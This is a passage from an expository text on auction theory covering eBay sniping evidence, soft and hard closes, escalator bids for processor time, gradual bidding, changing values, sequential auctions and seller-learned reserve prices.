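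Bidders overbid less than in Kagel and Levin's sealed auctions, where most bids were above value. In the two-stage versions, fewer than 10 percent of bids were above value. With sealed bids and with either hard close, the median final bid rose towards the bidder's value over the session. It stayed lower with the soft close, where leading bidders had no reason to raise their bids unless they were outbid. These lower bids didn't cost the seller anything, since the price depends on how much the losing bidder is willing to bid.

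### Evidence against collusive sniping

The laboratory result is evidence against the collusive equilibrium but can't rule it out on eBay. Gonzalez, Hasker and Sickles (2009), in *An Analysis of Strategic Behavior in eBay Auctions*, looked for it in auctions of computer monitors from the first half of 2000. They call the strategy "snipe or war" because bidders either all wait or all fight early.

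Gonzalez and colleagues first estimated from 6,543 auctions how a monitor's size, condition and other features affected its price, so that they could compare prices across different monitors. Under ordinary competitive bidding, these adjusted prices should have the same distribution whether the bid that set the price came early or late. Under snipe or war, the distributions should differ, since some competing bids are missing from auctions that end with sniping. They compared auctions where the price-setting bid came in the last 15, 30 or 60 seconds with auctions where it came earlier.

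Gonzalez and colleagues found no consistent difference of the kind the theory predicts. Prices set in the last minute differed from those set between 60 and 90 seconds before the end, and from those set more than 15 minutes before, but not from most of those in between. These results would fit the theory only if bids were at risk of arriving too late throughout the last 15 minutes, which is implausible. There was still no consistent pattern among price-setting bidders with some experience, who should be the most likely to use the strategy. Gonzalez and colleagues admit that a test designed to catch every version of snipe or war may be weak at detecting any particular one. The difference at 60 to 90 seconds remains unexplained.

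The strategy also looks less attractive in a crowded market. Gonzalez and colleagues estimate that a typical monitor auction had 57 potential bidders, including people who considered bidding but didn't. They proved that a version of the equilibrium can still exist with that many bidders, but in it only those with fairly low values wait, and the rest bid immediately. If there were no reserve price and 95 percent of late bids arrived, about 9 percent of auctions would end with a snipe.

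For a second test, reported in *Sniping and Squatting in Auction Markets*, Ely and Hossain (2006) bid in eBay auctions themselves. In the collusive equilibrium, an early bid starts a bidding war, and bidders snipe if no one bids early. Their opponents should therefore have sniped more often when Ely and Hossain didn't bid early, but there was no statistically significant increase. Only two of the 272 snipes that Ely and Hossain attempted failed to arrive. At that rate, each bidder in the earlier $10 example would gain less than 7 cents from collusive sniping, instead of 81 cents.

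### Whether sniping pays

In the laboratory, people who placed more early bids earned less. As Ely and Hossain point out, this result combines single truthful early bids with the repeated bids of incremental bidders, so it doesn't show that eBay's advice is bad. Their own experiment compared one early bid with one late bid of the same amount.

Researchers bid on new DVDs of popular films in 566 auctions in August and September 2004. For each film, they chose a maximum bid in advance and treated it as what the film was worth to them. They entered this bid on the first day in 294 auctions and used a sniping service to enter it within the last five seconds in the other 272. They alternated between the two methods as new auctions appeared, so the two groups of auctions should have been similar.

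Sniping raised their average surplus by about 18 cents; their average value was $14.05 and their average surplus was $1.32. The gain is statistically significant only if the calculation allows for similarities between auctions in the same batch, and there were only two batches. Gray and Reiley (2004), in *Measuring the Benefits to Sniping on eBay*, had run a similar experiment with pairs of identical items from the same seller. They also found a small benefit, but their sample was too small to distinguish it from zero.

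Ely and Hossain think the gain was small because two larger effects nearly cancelled each other out. When they bid early, incremental bidders responded by raising their bids, and an opponent's final bid was about $1.60 higher on average than when they sniped. But bidding early also deterred other bidders, so Ely and Hossain faced an average of 2.5 opponents, compared with 3.9 when they sniped. With many copies of the same DVD on sale, a newcomer who saw that one auction already had a bidder could go to another.

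Part of the difference in the number of opponents would appear even if early bids deterred nobody, because an early bid raises the price sooner, and some people with low values arrive to find it already too high and never bid. To avoid this effect, Ely and Hossain counted everyone who had bid before the final minute, including themselves if they had bid early. The count was still higher in the auctions where they planned to snipe, even though they hadn't yet bid in those.

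When Ely and Hossain sniped, sellers received 30 to 40 cents less, on an average price of $13.61. In an isolated auction where everyone else bids up to their value, the price would be the second-highest value whether one bidder bids early or late. The lower price is therefore evidence that some opponents were bidding incrementally and ran out of time to respond.

### What a soft close fixes

With a soft close like Amazon's, an attentive rival can always answer a late bid, so a sniper still risks a lost bid without the advantage of surprise. Ockenfels and Roth proved that sniping disappears in equilibrium when all bidders have the same known value, as in the $10 example. They assume that a bidder who would gain nothing either way prefers winning to losing.

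The proof works backwards. The auction can't be extended forever, because each new bid must raise the price and nobody will bid above $10. In the last possible extension, bidders push the price up to $10 before the final moment, while their bids are still certain to arrive. So in the extension before that, nobody can gain by waiting, since a late bid that arrives only triggers another extension in which the price rises to $10. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the original deadline.

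Even with a soft close, early truthful bidding isn't a dominant strategy, because the remedy depends on bidders staying until the auction actually ends. Suppose your rival bids more than $11 whenever you take the lead, but stops watching at the originally scheduled end. A late bid then still earns you $7.20 on average, while an early one earns nothing.

Most of the evidence suggests that sellers earn more with a soft close. Yahoo let sellers choose between the two rules, and Glover and Raviv (2012), in *Revenue non-equivalence between auctions with soft and hard closing mechanisms*, found that prices were $25 to $44 (13 to 20 percent) higher with a soft close. Sellers who choose a soft close may differ in other ways, but the laboratory experiment also suggests that soft closes raise more revenue. In simulations by Duffy and Ünver (2007), software bidders that gradually adapted their strategies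 came to bid late or early depending on the ending rule, and hard closes raised less revenue.

Some bidders snipe even in auctions with a soft close. Cao, Sha and colleagues (2019) found that bidders on Overstock, which used a soft close, sniped just before the period in which a new bid would extend the auction. This affected revenue more than sniping did on eBay. An attentive rival would still have had several minutes to respond, so the tactic presumably works against people who aren't watching.

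A soft close may also be the wrong choice for items that only experts can judge. In the antiques example, the dealer never wins a genuine piece under a soft close, because the collector always has time to outbid them. Dealers who expect this may bid in hard-close auctions instead, and the seller of a genuine antique then loses the only people who can recognise it. Roth and Ockenfels therefore don't recommend either rule for every kind of item. The laboratory comparison of revenue couldn't capture this effect, because it fixed the number of bidders at two and didn't let them choose between auctions.

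Besides extending the deadline, an auction can discourage late bidding with activity rules. The US government's auctions of radio spectrum use these rules to prevent companies from holding back their serious bids until the end.

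## Bidders who can act only at certain moments

A sniper on eBay gains when a rival has no time to respond. Some bidders struggle to respond in time throughout an auction, because they can't choose when to bid. The clearest example is a computer program that has to buy the processor time it runs on.

*Incentive Engineering* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) proposed that programs sharing a computer should buy its resources in a market, with an auction for each short slice of processor time. Programs with urgent tasks could bid more, and the rest could wait for the price to drop. But a suspended program can't bid, so it can't take part in an ascending or descending auction for the slice it needs. It could leave a sealed bid in advance, but then it might have no way to correct a bid that is too low. If it bids 10 cents and the price never falls below 12, it never runs, so it can't detect that it should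 raise its bid.

If a slice could never be worth more than 10 cents to the program, it shouldn't buy at 12, so losing the auction is the right result. But a program whose work can wait, though not forever, needs to bid low at first and more later, and it can't raise its bid while it is suspended. An ordinary first-come, first-served queue at least guarantees every program a turn, and Drexler and Miller wanted their auction to do the same.

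### Bids that rise by themselves

They started from the second-price rule, because it spares programs from guessing one another's bids, and added bids that rise automatically. They pictured an auction house full of escalators moving at different speeds:

1. A program picks an escalator and an initial bid, up to a maximum set by the house, and gives the house access to an account. The house takes a fee for handling the bid.
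2. The bid rises at the escalator's fixed rate while the program is suspended. One escalator stands still and holds fixed bids.
3. At the start of each slice, the house compares the top bids on all the escalators. The highest bidder runs for one slice and pays the second-highest bid.
4. If the highest bidder's account can't cover its bid, the program doesn't run. The house moves it to the stationary escalator with a bid equal to whatever is left in the account.

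The house has little work to do, since bids on the same escalator rise together and never change order.

Suppose the price of a slice is steady at P, and after each win a program starts bidding again from zero on an escalator that rises by R per slice. The bid takes P/R slices to reach the price, so the program gets roughly R/P of the processor's time. If R is 2 cents and P is 10 cents, it runs in one slice out of five. If the price doubles to 20 cents, it runs in one out of ten. In both cases it spends an average of 2 cents per slice of elapsed time, so the escalator's rate sets the program's budget.

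The price in turn depends on everyone's budgets. If ten programs all bid this way, each raising its bid by 2 cents per slice, the bids grow by a total of 20 cents per slice, and in a steady state the programs must spend that much too. The price settles at about 20 cents, and each program gets a tenth of the time. The programs take turns when all their bids start from zero and rise at the same rate.

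The maximum initial bid guarantees that no program on the fastest escalator waits forever, as long as it has the money. Suppose the maximum is 50 cents and the fastest escalator rises by 5 cents per slice. A bid that starts at zero on that escalator reaches 50 cents after ten slices. From then on no new bid can overtake it, because new bids start no higher than that and rise no faster. Only a limited number of bids are already ahead, and each drops out when it wins, so the program eventually gets its turn. Drexler and Miller thought the maximum would be unnecessary in an open market, where high prices would lead owners to add processors and buyers to hold back. This would limit the price, and a rising bid would eventually reach that limit.

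The drawback of this guarantee is that a rising bid no longer reflects what the task is worth to the program. Suppose a task is worth 15 cents. A fixed bid of 15 cents can't lose the program money but may never win, while a rising bid will eventually win, perhaps at a price of 40 cents. The slice goes to the program that has waited long enough on a fast enough escalator, even though another program may have had a better use for it.

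Drexler and Miller accepted this because they meant the rising bid as a default for programs that must finish their work whatever it costs. They recommended the stationary escalator for tasks of limited value, since a program can bid truthfully there, though it has no guarantee of a turn. Programs can also save money by choosing a slower escalator. When the price fluctuates, a fast-rising bid wins at a more or less random moment, while a slow one tends to win during a dip. Drexler and Miller left open how to set the maximum, how many escalators to provide and how fast they should move.

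The idea came back in 2020 as a way to set fees on Ethereum, a blockchain whose users bid to have their transactions processed. The Ethereum Foundation (2020) described Dan Finlay's "Escalator Algorithm" as a counter-proposal to another fee reform, EIP-1559. In the version outlined in *Another simple Gas fee model*, a user names a minimum price and the offer rises from there. Deribit Insights noted that users would still be in a first-price auction. A winner would therefore pay whatever their own bid had risen to, whereas the 1988 design charged the second-highest bid.

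### Chances to bid at random times

People in online auctions can bid whenever they like, but most check the auction only occasionally. In *Gradual Bidding in eBay-like Auctions* (2013), Ambrus, Burns and Ishii model this by giving each bidder chances to bid at random times. These chances follow a Poisson process, so one is equally likely to come at any moment, however long ago the last one was. At each chance, a bidder sees the current price and can place several bids in a row, or leave a proxy bid so they don't need to come back.

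In the simplest example, two bidders each value the item at $4, and both know this. Bidding starts at zero and rises in steps of $1, and the price is the second-highest bid. Each bidder gets an average of one chance to bid during the auction, so each has a 37 percent probability of getting none.

In one equilibrium, both bid $4 at their first chance. In another, whoever is behind bids just enough to take the lead. The table compares the two:

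| | Both bid truthfully | Both raise by the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| No bids | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Sells for $0 | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| Sells for $1 | – | 27.1% |
| Sells for $2 | – | 9.7% |
| Sells for $3 | – | 2.5% |
| Sells for $4 | 40.0% | 0.6% |
| Seller's average revenue | $1.60 | $0.57 |
| Average surplus per bidder | $0.93 | $1.45 |

If only one bidder gets a chance to bid, they win the item for nothing under either strategy. In the 40 percent of cases where both get a chance, the price is always $4 under truthful bidding but averages about $1.42 under gradual bidding.

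To see why a bidder would go along with this, suppose the item is worth $4 to you, your rival leads with a bid of $1, the price is zero, and you get a chance to bid. Bidding either $2 or $4 puts you in the lead at a price of $1 and earns you $3 if your rival never returns. If your rival does return, they will keep bidding until they lead or the price reaches $4. Against your $4 bid, they push the price to $4, and you win but gain nothing. Against your $2 bid, they take the lead at a price of $2, and you might get another chance to bid, retake the lead at $3 and gain $1. So the $4 bid is worse, even though it wouldn't require you to come back.

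The proof of truthful bidding doesn't apply here because it assumes the highest rival bid is fixed. In this auction, how high your rival goes depends on what you have bid. Ambrus and colleagues call gradual bidding a self-enforcing form of implicit collusion. Bidders don't have to make an agreement or punish anyone, because raising by the minimum is the best reply to a rival who does the same. Fully rational bidders bid gradually in this model, although economists had mostly regarded the practice as naive or irrational.

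### When it pays to wait

In a longer auction, bidders may also pass up chances to bid. Suppose each bidder gets an average of one chance per unit of time. With two units left, the price is $2 and your rival leads with a bid of $3. If you take the lead, the price goes to $3, and you gain $1 only if your rival gets no more chances. The probability of that is 14 percent, so bidding now is worth about 14 cents.

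If you do nothing, your rival has no reason to bid either, and the price stays at $2. You can wait until one unit of time is left and then bid at your next chance, a plan worth about 37 cents. Once less than a unit is left, you should bid at any chance you get, because you may not get another.

In an equilibrium that Ambrus and colleagues describe for an auction lasting two units of time, someone bids early and nothing more happens until about 1.13 units are left. The bidders may then raise the price as far as $2, but go no further until the final unit. Each bidder's average surplus is $1.44. The seller averages about $1.05, compared with $2.99 if both bidders were truthful. (Ambrus and colleagues give the seller's revenue as $0.58, but they seem to have reused the shorter auction's probability of a sale.) Researchers have found a similar pattern on eBay, where bids have a small peak near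 the beginning and a large one near the end.

If an auction is already long enough for bidders to wait, giving them more frequent chances to bid doesn't help the seller, because they start bidding correspondingly closer to the end. The same pattern appears when bidders pay more attention as the deadline approaches, as long as nobody can watch continuously.

Bidders can delay even longer if they expect any early bid to make everyone switch to truthful bidding. The table shows the seller's average revenue in the worst equilibrium of this kind, where bidders wait as long as they can and then raise by the minimum:

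| Number of bidders | Item worth $5 to each | Item worth $10 to each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.55 | $0.50 |
| 5 | $1.28 | $1.13 |
| 15 | $2.41 | $2.10 |

In a long auction with truthful bidders, the seller would receive nearly the full $5 or $10. Even in this worst case, revenue would approach the full value as the number of bidders grew without limit, but fifteen bidders are far too few.

The seller earns less from the more valuable item. Bidders have more to lose from a bidding war over it, so they wait longer. The extra value could raise the price only if the bidding got past $5, and bidders rarely have time to place that many bids.

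If the bidders' values differ, gradual bidding can also give the item to the bidder who values it less. Suppose one bidder values it at $6 and the other at $4, and the auction is very long. Under truthful bidding, the $6 bidder always wins and pays $4. In another equilibrium, the $4 bidder opens with a bid of $1, and the $6 bidder waits until 1.67 units of time are left. An earlier bid would give the $4 bidder more time to return and push the price from $1 to $4. About 19 percent of the time, the $6 bidder gets no chance to bid after waiting, and the $4 bidder wins the item for nothing. The $6 bidder's average surplus still rises from $2 to $2.57, while the seller's average revenue falls from $4 to about $2.30.

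Ambrus and colleagues suggest that sellers could set a high reserve price, require larger steps between bids or allow each person only one bid. A one-bid limit would be hard to enforce online, where one person can open several accounts. They didn't work out which remedy is best. Their model also implies that if all the likely bidders already know about the sale, a quick auction may earn more than a long one.

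### Why sniping unravels without a last moment

Random chances to bid also undermine the collusive sniping equilibrium that Ockenfels and Roth proposed. In the earlier example, two bidders each valued the item at $10 and the opening price was $1. Sniping earned each bidder 81 cents on average, while bidding early earned them nothing.

Now suppose chances to bid come at random, and both bidders plan to bid $10 at their first chance in the final hour. Each has a 90 percent probability of getting at least one chance in that hour. You get a chance just before it starts. If you bid $10 now, you win at $1 whenever your rival gets no chance in the final hour, which happens 10 percent of the time, so your average gain is 90 cents. If you wait, you also need another chance yourself, which lowers your average gain to 81 cents. You therefore do better to bid now, and so would your rival in your position.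 The plan has to start earlier, but then each of you is tempted to bid just before the new starting time.

The two models differ in when a rival can respond to a bid. In Ockenfels and Roth's model, a rival can certainly respond during one period, which is followed by a single moment when nobody can. When chances to bid arrive at random, a response is never certain and never impossible, so bidding slightly early hardly changes the risk that a rival will respond.

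Waiting can still be an equilibrium if the bidders bid gradually afterward, because a bidding war would cost them more. In the $4 example, each bidder averages about $1.45 by waiting for the gradual phase. A bidder who opened with 1.5 units of time left, and provoked a truthful reply, would average only 89 cents.

The assumption that chances to bid come at random seems to fit people who bid by hand better than people who use sniping services, which can bid in the last few seconds and rarely fail.

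Moroni (2016), in *Sniping in Proxy Auctions with Deadlines*, found far fewer equilibria when chances to bid come at random. Bidders in this model don't know one another's values, and Moroni keeps only the equilibria that survive small mistakes. In the only outcome left, everyone bids their value at their first chance. But if there is any possibility of a shill bidder, who tries to raise the price without winning, bidders wait until late in every equilibrium. The same is true if some bidders might raise their bids in small steps out of habit, so a few confused bidders could be enough to make all the others wait.

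Ambrus and colleagues also found gradual equilibria in a case where bidders don't know one another's values, so Moroni's stricter test probably explains much of the disagreement. Moroni reports that the timing of bids on eBay fits the model's predictions. This is evidence that bidders wait, but both models can produce waiting.

With so many equilibria, researchers inferring bidders' values from their bids can't safely assume any particular one. In *Bidding frictions in ascending auctions*, Barkley, Groeger and Miller (2021) assume only that bidders avoid dominated strategies. They apply this method to a monthly market in which local banks compete for deposit securities and often raise the bid by more than they need to.

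### Values that change during the auction

The bidders in these models know from the start what the item is worth to them, but during a week-long auction a bidder's plans may change or a similar item may turn up elsewhere. *Bidding Dynamics in Auctions* (Hopenhayn and Saeedi, 2016) studies bidders whose private values change while they wait for random chances to bid. They can raise an earlier bid but can't lower it.

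Suppose you are bidding for a concert ticket. Depending on how your week goes, the ticket will be worth between $0 and $100 to you by the end of the auction, with every amount equally likely. You can bid now, and there is a 50 percent chance you can bid again once you know what the ticket is worth to you.

If you were certain not to return, your best bid would be $50, your average value. But if you return and find that the ticket is worth more than your bid, you will raise the bid. Today's bid therefore matters only if you don't return, or if you return and find that the ticket is worth less than you bid. Your best bid today is the ticket's average value across those cases.

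The answer is $41.42. Half the time you don't return, and the ticket is worth $50 on average. About 21 percent of the time you return and find it worth less than $41.42, and then it averages $20.71. Taking these cases together, the average is $41.42. In general, if p is the chance of returning and F(b) is the chance that the final value is below b, the right bid satisfies

b = [(1 − p) × average value + p × F(b) × average value when it is below b] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × F(b)].

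The better your chance of returning, the less you should bid now. If p is 90 percent, the right bid for the ticket is about $24. As p approaches 100 percent, the bid falls towards zero, and you do nearly all your bidding at the end.

Hopenhayn and Saeedi call this adverse selection against your future self. As in the winner's curse, the bid takes effect mainly when the news is bad, but here the news is about your own plans. Bidders don't bid too little on average. In the ticket example, your final bid averages exactly $50 when you include the times you return and raise it.

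Part of the argument for truthful bidding still holds. If bids are sealed and the bidders' values are independent, your best bid depends on what you predict about your own future, but not on what rivals do. If bidders can see one another's bids, as on eBay, bidding this way is still an equilibrium, but Hopenhayn and Saeedi can't rule out other equilibria.

With many opportunities to bid instead of two, the rule is still to bid what you expect the item to be worth at the end, assuming that you never raise this bid. Under fairly mild conditions, shading shrinks as the deadline approaches, because you are less likely to get another chance to bid. You may therefore raise your bid even if your expected value hasn't changed and nobody has outbid you.

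### Changing values on eBay

Hopenhayn and Saeedi fitted the model to eBay auctions from the first week of June 2014. They chose tablets, event tickets and artworks under $500, for which private values seemed a reasonable assumption. More than 30 percent of bidders bid more than once. Among tablet bidders who bid both in the first half of an auction and in its last tenth, the median increase in bid was 33 percent.

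In the fitted model, values drift up and down at random and chances to bid follow a Poisson process. Hopenhayn and Saeedi chose the parameters so that simulated auctions matched the number of bidders, the number of bids per bidder, the spread of early bids and the size of later increases. They didn't use the timing of winning bids, so that serves as a test:

| | Tablets | Tickets | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
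| Average number of bidders arriving | 13.9 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Further chances to bid over a full auction | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Typical drift in value over a full auction, relative to the average value | 43% | 46% | 111% |
| Winning bids in the last tenth, model | 30% | 24% | 19% |
| Winning bids in the last tenth, eBay | 85% | 77% | 63% |

If values never changed, 10 percent of winning bids in the model would come in the last tenth of the auction. For tablets, the drift in values alone raises this to 26.5 percent. Bidders' values spread further apart over time, so the highest one is more likely to appear late. Shading adds another 3.5 points, bringing the total to 30 percent.

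Hopenhayn and Saeedi estimate that the model explains 63 percent of the unevenness in the timing of winning bids for tablets, and about half for the other two categories, by a broader measure that covers the whole auction. But the model misses most of the rush at the very end. They suggest that this rush occurs because people pay more attention to auctions that are about to close, and because sniping software holds back bids people decided on earlier.

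The results also can't show how common gradual bidding is. The model can't produce it, so when someone placed several bids within two minutes of each other, Hopenhayn and Saeedi counted only the last.

They then simulated auctions in which bidders could lower their bids as well as raise them, though only when they got a chance to bid. Nobody would have a reason to shade, because a bidder who returned could correct a bid in either direction. The table shows the average changes:

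| | Tablets | Tickets | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the item to the winner | +0.76% | +1.10% | +1.40% |
| Price | +1.27% | +1.26% | +3.17% |
| Bidders' surplus | −1.67% | +0.68% | −1.00% |

When bidders can lower their bids, the person who values the item most wins slightly more often, because final bids are closer to bidders' values. Final bids are also more spread out, which tends to raise the second-highest bid, so sellers gain in all three categories. Bidders gain only in the ticket auctions, where the better match outweighs the higher price. All these changes are small, so a ban on lowering bids does little harm in this model. People who use sniping software can already avoid the ban, because they can change a planned bid until the software submits it.

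## Auctions held one after another

A bidder who loses today may still profit by bidding for a similar item tomorrow, whereas in the original proof a loser earns nothing. Suppose a ticket is worth $80 to you, you want only one, and you expect an average surplus of $20 from later auctions if you lose this one. Winning today at a price of r gives you 80 − r, but you give up the $20, so you gain from winning only if r is below $60. Your best bid is therefore $60.

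In general, the right bid is the item's value minus the option value of losing, which is the surplus you can expect from later auctions if you lose this one. If the option value is fixed, the original proof still holds with v replaced by v minus the option value. Often it isn't fixed, because it depends on which rivals remain in the later auctions.

### Two identical items sold in turn

Vickrey worked out an example in his 1961 paper. N bidders each want one of two identical items, and their values are spread evenly between $0 and $100. The seller holds a second-price auction for the first item, the winner leaves, and the rest bid for the second item.

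Nothing follows the second sale, so truthful bidding is weakly dominant there. To find the right bid in the first sale, consider when a slightly higher bid would change the result:

1. It matters only if the highest rival bid is almost equal to yours. If everyone uses the same rule, that rival's value is almost equal to your own value, v.
2. If you lose to that rival, they leave, and you have the highest value among the remaining bidders. You will win the second sale.
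3. You will then pay the highest of the other N−2 values. These are spread evenly between zero and v, so the highest averages (N−2)/(N−1) of v.
4. You should therefore pay up to that amount in the first sale, and no more.

So the equilibrium bid in the first sale is

(N−2)/(N−1) × value.

Each bidder bids half of their value when there are three bidders and three-quarters when there are five. In the last sale, the remaining bidders bid their full value.

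With three bidders, the values average $75, $50 and $25, from highest to lowest. The first item sells for half the second-highest value, or $25 on average. The second sells for the lowest value, which also averages $25. With N bidders, both prices average $100 × (N−2)/(N+1). The two prices can still differ in a particular case. If the values are $80, $60 and $50, the first item sells for $30 and the second for $50.

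The seller could avoid all this by offering both items at the same time and charging each winner the highest rejected bid. Bidders who want only one item could then bid truthfully, and the average price would be the same. Vickrey thought sellers usually sold items one after another partly because the items might differ slightly in quality.

In successive sales, bidders have to guess again. Half of your value is the right bid only if your rivals follow the formula too. The table shows the best first bid for someone with a value of $80 and two rivals, who will bid truthfully in the second sale whatever they do in the first:

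| Each rival's bid in the first sale | Your best bid in the first sale |
|---|---|
| Half of their value | $40 (a lower bid does equally well) |
| All of their value | $0, so that you never win |
| A quarter of their value | $25 or more, so that you always win |

If your rivals bid their full values today, the stronger one will pay a high price and leave, and you will face only the weaker one tomorrow. In that case, bidding nothing today earns you about $47 on average, while bidding $80 earns you about $30. If your rivals bid only a quarter of their values today, today's price will be well below tomorrow's.

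The formula also assumes that everyone's value comes from the same distribution. Vickrey expected that if the distributions differed, successive sales would fail to give the items to the bidders who valued them most, but he found even the simplest such case too complicated to analyse.

### When your bid can't affect later prices

Repeated auctions are easier for a bidder who is too small to affect later prices. Economists call such a bidder a price taker. Suppose you have three days to buy a ticket worth $80 to you, and each day the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, whatever happened before. You can work out your bids backwards from the last day:

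| Day | Value of losing | Your best bid |
|---|---|---|
| Last | $0 | $80 |
| Second | $32.00 | $48.00 |
| First | $43.52 | $36.48 |

You still need to know how prices tend to vary, but you don't need to know who your rivals are or how they choose their bids.

A bidder may also want to win many times. *Bring Your Own Objective* (Narang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes DMart, a system in which data transfers inside a datacentre bid for the use of network links. The auctions repeat every round trip, the time a message takes to reach its destination and return. A transfer usually has to win many auctions to finish. In each one it bids the marginal gain from winning, which is its expected payoff from then on if it wins minus its expected payoff if it loses, with later payments taken into account.

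Narang and colleagues proved that this bid is weakly dominant for a price taker. They take any bidding plan and replace the bid in one round with the marginal gain, leaving the rest of the plan unchanged. Later prices don't change, so the new bid affects the bidder's payoff only through the result of this round, and the proof for a single auction shows that it can't do worse than the old bid. Making the same replacement in every round completes the proof.

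The price-taking assumption excludes several kinds of strategy. A bidder whose transfer isn't urgent might overbid early to delay urgent transfers past their deadlines, so that those bidders drop out and later rounds become cheaper. Rivals might also learn from a bid, or the seller might use it to set the reserve price in a later auction.

The proof also assumes that losing is worth the same to you whatever bid beat you. It therefore doesn't cover the example of two identical items, even though a losing bid there doesn't affect the second sale. When a higher bid beats you today, your remaining rivals' values are likely to be higher too, so you can expect to pay more tomorrow.

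Narang and colleagues accept that real datacentres don't always fit the assumption, so they designed DMart to bring bidders closer to it. The bidding software sees a pooled distribution of past prices instead of the current price on each link, and the whole bill for a transfer is due at the end. These measures make manipulation harder to learn, but someone who already knows how can still profit from it. The system relies on bidders cooperating and has no full defence against groups that coordinate their bids.

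Sometimes winning now changes what the next item is worth to the bidder. An advertiser, for example, may gain little from showing the same person an ad twice in one minute. In *Learning to Bid in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Dynamic Values*, Heymann and Sakhi (2026) study bidders whose value depends on the time since they last won. Such a bidder has to weigh the gain from winning now against the effect on later values. Heymann and Sakhi show that a bidder can learn to do this nearly as well as theory allows, even if the results arrive only as totals at the end.

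### New buyers and the next auction to close

On sites like eBay, new buyers keep arriving between auctions. *Information Revelation and Random Entry in Sequential Ascending Auctions* (Said, 2008) models a market that sells one item per period. Each buyer wants one item and prefers to buy sooner, and a new buyer may arrive in any period.

Suppose a buyer's surplus shrinks by a tenth for each day of waiting. If only two buyers are left and no more are coming, the one who loses today gets tomorrow's item for free. For a buyer who values an item at $80, losing today is therefore worth $72 whatever the other buyer's value is, so bidding $80 − $72 = $8 is weakly dominant.

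Now suppose three buyers, who value the item at $80, $60 and $30, bid in an ascending auction, with more sales to follow and no new buyers arriving. The $30 buyer drops out at $5.70, because that buyer can get an item for free in two days. The other two can infer the $30 value from this. The $60 buyer could win tomorrow at $3, the price at which the $30 buyer would then drop out. Tomorrow's gain of $57 is worth nine-tenths as much today, or $51.30, so the $60 buyer stays in today's auction until the price reaches $8.70. The $80 buyer wins at that price.

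Said proved that this kind of bidding remains an equilibrium when new buyers arrive at random, and that it is efficient. A buyer needs to know only how many others are present and the values of those who have already dropped out, and can ignore everything from earlier auctions. (A buyer who could hide their arrival would be a separate problem.)

Sealed bids don't show who is present, so newcomers know they have arrived, but the other buyers have to guess whether anyone new has. In Said's example, a newcomer therefore outbids a buyer who values the item more. The example is unconvincing, because the losing buyer could have gained by bidding higher. Only a newcomer could outbid this buyer, who should therefore have bid as if one had arrived.

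*Last-Minute Bidding in Sequential Auctions with Unobserved, Stochastic Entry* (Hendricks, Onur and Wiseman, 2012) studies how eBay bidders move from one auction to the next. Its data cover 1,817 auctions of one model of graphing calculator in the summer of 2003. Half of these auctions closed within 14 minutes of the previous one.

Of the 720 bidders studied, 585 lost their first auction, and 429 of these bid in another. Of the 135 who won, 110 never bid again. So most bidders wanted one calculator and kept trying until they got it or gave up, much as the theory assumes.

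Some apparent sniping could be people bidding in whichever auction closes next. To check, Hendricks and colleagues measured when bids arrived during the period in which each auction was the next to close. About 5 percent of these bids came in the first 2 percent of that period, just after the previous auction had ended, which suggests that some bidders went straight to the next one. But 20 to 25 percent came in the last 2 percent, so closely spaced auctions don't explain most late bids.

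In their model, all bidders have the same value but don't know how many others are in the market. Everyone bids below that value, but they bid closer to it when they expect more competition later. Newcomers expect more competition because each knows of at least one bidder the others don't, which is the newcomer. They therefore bid higher and win more often.

Newcomers won more often in the calculator auctions, and prices were higher when more bidders had lost in recent auctions. These patterns fit the model but don't measure how much people shaded their bids, and the data mix new and used calculators. An earlier study by Robert Zeithammer, which Hendricks and colleagues cite, found more direct evidence that eBay bidders bid less when close substitutes come up for sale more often.

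### When the seller learns from past bids

A losing bid can also affect later auctions because the seller remembers it. To set a good reserve price, a seller needs to know what bidders are likely to pay, and past bids are the obvious evidence. The reserve can matter a great deal in online advertising, because many auctions attract only one bidder, who then pays the reserve.

Suppose an ad slot is worth $80 to you both today and tomorrow. Your only rival bids $30 each day. There is no reserve today, but tomorrow's reserve will be three-quarters of today's highest bid.

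| Your bid today | Price today | Price tomorrow | Your total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $30 | $60 | $70 |
| $40 | $30 | $30 | $100 |

Shading costs you nothing today, because you still win at $30, and it saves you $30 tomorrow. If you weren't sure what your rival would bid, you would have to weigh that saving against the risk of losing today.

With no rival bidders, you may have to give up a purchase to get a better price. Suppose you value an item at $80 on each of two days, and today's reserve is $60. The seller will keep the reserve at $60 tomorrow if you buy today, and cut it to $20 if you don't. Buying on both days gives you a surplus of $20 each day, or $40 in total, and the seller receives $120. Refusing today gives you a surplus of $60 tomorrow, and the seller receives only $20. Refusing is better for you if a dollar of surplus tomorrow is worth more than 50 cents to you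 today.

In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) asked how well any seller can do against a buyer like this over T rounds. The seller announces a pricing algorithm in advance, and the buyer responds in whatever way earns the most. The seller's strategic regret is the difference between what they earn and what they could have earned by charging a truthful buyer the best fixed price.

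The answer depends on the buyer's patience. Give each round a weight for how much the buyer cares about surplus in it, starting at 1 and never rising, and call the sum of the weights T_γ. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Amin and colleagues proved that for every pricing algorithm there is some kind of buyer against whom

strategic regret ≥ T_γ/12.

If the buyer is perfectly patient, T_γ equals T, so the loss grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds. With values of up to $100 and 1,200 rounds, the loss is at least $10,000, or more than $8 a round. If each round matters 10 percent less to the buyer than the one before, T_γ is never more than 10, and the lower bound on the loss stays below $84 however many rounds there are.

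The proof treats the whole series as a single sale. A buyer can always act as if they had a different value, so the algorithm amounts to a menu from which a patient buyer picks the best deal. The seller could have offered a similar menu in a single sale without learning anything.

The seller can learn what price to charge when buyers are impatient. One of the paper's algorithms alternates between testing several prices and charging the price that did best in the test. A buyer has no reason to lie while the seller is charging that price, because those decisions don't affect later prices. Lying during a test means turning down good purchases, so if the test is long enough, an impatient buyer loses more by lying than they gain from lower prices later.

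### Limiting the incentive to bid low

In *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2014) found that a constant reserve is optimal if the seller already knows the distribution of values and that distribution satisfies a standard condition. The seller benefits from learning from bids only when unsure about the distribution.

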